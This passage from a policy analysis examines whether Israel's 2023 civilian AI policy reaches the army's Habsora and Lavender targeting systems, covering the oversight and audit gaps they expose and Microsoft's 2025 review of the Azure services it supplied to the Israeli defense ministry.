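The claim about harm is convincing as a claim about what is at stake. A biased credit model can deny someone a loan, while a mistaken identification in Gaza can kill a family, even if analysts check targets as carefully as the IDF says. It is harder to show how many deaths the software caused. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Some of the most lethal choices in the officers' accounts, such as bombing people at home and accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths, were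 human policies. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. Sylvia also puts the blame "solely on human choices".

This objection weakens the argument less than it might seem. If the fault lies in how people set thresholds and check results, then the rules for those people are missing or have failed. Software also affects which policies are practical. The sources said the army turned to automation because its staff could not investigate tens of thousands of junior militants one by one.

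The policy does not cover the army's use of these systems, and as far as outsiders can tell, no other public AI rules do either.

The conclusion goes too far, because the law of armed conflict and the army's internal procedure still apply. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the uses with the most at stake have no public rules written for AI. It also doesn't follow that the innovation ministry should have written such rules.

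### Critics of the policy and critics of the army

Few critics of the targeting systems cite Israel's 2023 civilian AI policy, and the following arguments do not depend on it. OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024) reports that UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of both systems in April 2024 because of the harm to civilians and the destruction of civilian infrastructure. Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute, treats Habsora as part of an "algorithmic intensification" of military killing. Human Rights Watch bases its case on privacy rights and the laws of war. It argues that those laws presume a person is a civilian, whereas software that rates a whole population for suspicion creates the opposite presumption. Sylvia criticizes military practice, having found no sign that the army was using the results of its strikes to correct its models.

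Those who criticized the policy by name were mostly concerned with issues other than military use. The Israel Tech Policy Institute objected that the policy covers only the private sector, although AI in the public sector "may have far-reaching consequences". It did not mention the army, and the next sentence of its critique, about the separate committee on the public service, suggests that it had civilian government in mind. The institute saw advantages in a flexible framework but thought Israel should eventually legislate.

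Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues had objected to the same limit a year earlier, in the Israel Democracy Institute's response to the 2022 draft, dated 24 December 2022. The response also carries the names of the Hebrew University's Federmann Center and a laboratory at McMaster University in Canada. They pointed out that state authorities already used learning systems, and warned that ignoring the public sector would lead to duplication and contradictions later. They wanted legislation because they thought voluntary principles could serve as a fig leaf, and companies could ignore them when profits were at stake.

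Their proposals for outright bans came closer to security matters. They feared that Israel would become a "backyard" where companies developed systems that other countries prohibit, and they cited its offensive cyber industry as an example. They recommended that Israel adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU's proposed AI law, including those on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on social scoring by public authorities.

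They would have allowed exceptions to these bans only for national security, and only if the security authorities used the systems proportionately and when needed. The proposal covered surveillance and scoring, not the choice of targets for air strikes. But it would have set public conditions for those agencies, and the policy published a year later contains no such conditions.

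## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

The case for a civilian-only policy depends on the army's own controls working, and the reporting on Habsora and Lavender suggests that those controls failed early in the Gaza war. Several Israeli institutions have had reason to investigate this since 2023, but none appears to have published a finding on AI targeting.

### Oversight that outsiders cannot check

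ACRI came closest to getting an answer. On 18 February 2024 the army answered ACRI's freedom-of-information request about Habsora by describing the human checks. Eleven days later the army's lawyers wrote that the system's use was "fully consistent with the legal obligations that apply to the IDF", according to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*. On 17 April, two weeks after the Lavender article, ACRI and the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group, asked the Attorney General to set up an independent investigation from outside the army. ACRI's account mentions no reply.

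When ACRI filed its request, The Jerusalem Post expected a petition to the High Court of Justice to follow. None is publicly known, and a petition might not have produced a ruling. Medina (2025), in *המשפט הישראלי במלחמת עזה (2023-2025)* ("Israeli law in the Gaza war"), studied the Supreme Court's wartime decisions up to early April 2025. He found that the judges helped solve particular problems, but late and mostly by prompting the government during hearings. They almost entirely avoided ruling on whether the government's earlier policy had been lawful. In the 2006 targeted-killings case, by contrast, the court had laid down general conditions.

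The State Comptroller audited work on AI at the Ministry of Defense and other bodies from June 2023 to March 2024, a period that includes the months when the army reportedly relied on Lavender most. But the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) evaluates the national AI program: its budgets, computing power, research staff and lack of a single body in charge. It acknowledges the operational use of AI in the war only in passing, before describing how AI helped to locate hostages. It insists that people must remain central to decisions, but in a passage about the government's failure to approve the civilian policy.

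His audits of the war itself have faced other obstacles. One report covers only civilian matters because the Comptroller and the IDF are in dispute over the military ones, according to Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for war failings on civilian matters*. The Jerusalem Post reports that court proceedings have stalled his broader investigations into the failures around 7 October 2023, including those on intelligence.

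Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who had released the 2022 draft as minister, later chaired a Knesset subcommittee on AI. At her request, the Knesset's research center reviewed national AI strategies, finishing eight days after the Lavender article came out. The review, *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024), lists dual-use applications among the topics of Israeli policy for 2023 and 2024, but Goldschmidt's summary does not discuss targeting. He also knew of no national AI ethics body in Israel, although Germany, Britain and Singapore had created them.

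The army's main disclosure is still its public account of the two systems, which describes the rules now "in force" and says that the IDF updates its targeting procedure as needed. The IDF has published no earlier version, so outsiders cannot tell whether analysts had to meet the same requirements in October 2023, when the practices described by the anonymous officers began. In its 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF said that its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war, but this does not establish how much checking each target received.

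The same reply says that "exceptional incidents" are thoroughly investigated, whereas the 2006 judgment called for an independent investigation after every targeted killing. The difference matters for software that makes mistakes at a regular rate. If Lavender wrongly marked a man and the army killed him at home, the army's records might show an ordinary successful strike, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

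The public still does not know the error rate of either system, how Lavender's threshold changed over time, or whether military lawyers ever reviewed the software as a weapon.

A fairly modest audit could settle much of the argument. An inspector with security clearance would draw strike files at random from October 2023 and from a later month. For each file, the inspector would record what the software had suggested, which intelligence the analyst opened, how long the review took and who approved the target. The inspector could publish only the totals, without necessarily exposing sources or methods. Similarly, when the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) audited an unnamed area of defense activity, a Knesset subcommittee released only parts of the report to protect state security. The audit would fail if the army kept no such records, and the army has not said whether it did.

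### Lavender measured against the policy's principles

If the ministry had applied its policy to the army, the Lavender system the officers described would have conflicted with parts of the policy, though less clearly than a critic might expect.

The reported practice looks worst on human oversight. The policy lists oversight as a challenge for regulators to work out and sets no minimum. But oversight is of little use unless the person can catch the machine's mistakes, and an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male can catch only mistakes about the target's sex. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the peak list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 18 or 19 officers a year.

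Elliott reports that Mimran and Dahan say tools like Lavender are only "a very preliminary" part of the army's process and that more careful work follows. If so, the 20 seconds would matter much less, but the officers said no such work followed for suspected junior militants.

The principle on explanation is harder to apply. Since no army will notify its targets, a workable military version would give the explanation to the analyst instead. The army says Habsora already does this, and if Lavender is the database the army describes, Lavender should too. But the officers say the army did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence, and an explanation doesn't protect anyone if the analyst can skip it.

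The army's reported test meets part of the policy's standard for reliability. Ynetnews describes the check behind the 90 percent figure as a random sample, and a few hundred cases are enough for a reasonable estimate. With 300 cases, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

The army reportedly kept changing the threshold. Each change called for a new test, but the officers mention none in their accounts. IEMed warns that even with accurate software, a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a more basic problem. Even if the policy had covered military uses, it would not have settled whether the data were good enough, because it sets no acceptable error rate and its only guidance to regulators is to adapt their rules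 to the risk.

It is least clear whether Lavender would have conflicted with the principle of accountability. The IDF can point to a commander who approves each strike, but that commander relies on the target file. If the file names the wrong man, the fault might lie with the officer who lowered the threshold, the team that chose the training data or the superior who waived a closer check. The IDF has not said publicly whether it has held anyone in those positions responsible for a mistake.

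The principles are not binding, so even a clear conflict would not have given anyone a legal remedy. The innovation ministry was also poorly placed to supervise the IDF. The State Comptroller found that the ministry had stopped leading national AI policy after the change of government around the start of 2023.

The procedure the IDF describes is stricter than the six principles and binds every intelligence officer. If it did not prevent 20-second checks, the voluntary principles probably would not have either.

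The officers, however, did not describe themselves as breaking the rules. They said the army had given them permission to rely on Lavender's lists. Commanders can relax an internal procedure without anyone outside the army noticing. With a published minimum standard, they would have had to amend or ignore a text that judges and members of the Knesset could read. The orders issued in October 2023 would show whether commanders gave the officers this permission. If they did, a public rule might have made them hesitate. If the officers acted on their own, the army needed better enforcement, and a wider AI policy would have added little.

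### Contractors and cloud suppliers

A civilian-only policy works best if civilian and military AI are separate products from separate companies. Often they are not, and even a pure defense contractor is a private business. Elbit, for example, developed Legion-X, which lets an operator control several unmanned vehicles at once, according to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*. Because Elbit is a private business, the wording of the 2023 policy covers it, though the policy names no regulator for defense work.

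Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007 requires these companies to get a license from the Ministry of Defense to market or export defense equipment, know-how and services, including dual-use items meant for foreign militaries. The law governs who may receive the technology but sets no standards for how the IDF uses it at home. A company might therefore need a license to sell targeting software to another country but could supply it to the IDF without meeting any published AI standard.

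Cloud suppliers are harder to classify. Microsoft sells the Israeli Ministry of Defense storage and AI services, such as translation, that civilian customers also buy. According to Associated Press reporting cited by Fortune, the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. A mistranslated phone call could therefore contribute to a decision about whom to attack.

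Unlike the Israeli policy, Microsoft's contracts impose binding, AI-specific conditions on the defense ministry. In a statement first published in May, Microsoft (2025) said its terms require customers, including the ministry, to use human oversight and access controls with its AI. Microsoft said then that it had found no breach, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

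On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review, and on 25 September it announced that it had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, wrote that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said that the reviewers had examined only Microsoft's own business records and never the customer's data. He credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

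The cutoff had limited practical effect. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before the cutoff. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

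Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026. It leaves the findings unchanged and confirms that the ministry still buys the company's cloud and AI services, including translation. Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national-security contracts and periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change. It had already opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder pointed out that the report does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The subsidiary's general manager left and Microsoft France took over its management, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The institute attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to criticism from Microsoft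 employees.

The Microsoft case is the best available evidence on limits set by suppliers, though it concerned surveillance and Microsoft has not said that its services helped to select targets. Microsoft withdrew services from a military unit seven weeks after a newspaper article, whereas ACRI had been asking Israeli authorities about Habsora since 2023 and had not obtained an outside review. But Microsoft had found nothing wrong until people outside the company spoke to reporters, and the customer could move its data to a competitor. Suppliers also enforce only their own terms, which they can change.

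Outsiders can't judge how much of this work a civilian regulator could oversee without knowing which companies build, host and maintain each targeting system. The innovation ministry could itself settle the simpler question of whether its policy applies to private firms' defense work.

### National policy since 2023

The government has since put the separation in writing, at least for its national AI program. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that it does not cover defense preparations related to AI, which "the responsible entities", unnamed in that passage, handle separately. The English summary of the 2023 policy has no such express exclusion, but the 2025 program is a plan for investment and adoption, not a set of ethical principles.

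The defense establishment is nonetheless a partner in the program. The Ministry of Defense's research directorate belongs to the forum behind the program, which has a budget of about 1 billion shekels for 2021 to 2026 and aims, among other things, to develop dual-use technology with other countries. The directorate was also responsible for an AI language model in Hebrew and Arabic, intended largely for public services. It signed the 37-million-shekel agreement for the model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the program's first phase, and the State Comptroller criticized the delay. No civilian AI body is known to have a role in military projects similar to the directorate's role in this civilian one.

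Progress on the civilian side has been slow. In November 2024 the Comptroller concluded that Israel had no long-term national AI strategy. In April 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority still treated the 2023 policy as the country's approach to regulation. It made AI in the public sector one of the program's five objectives, but its executive summary mentions no finished version of the separate public-sector policy that the ministry promised in 2023. The cabinet approved a newer national plan in June 2026, but Israel appears to have published no rules for military or security AI.
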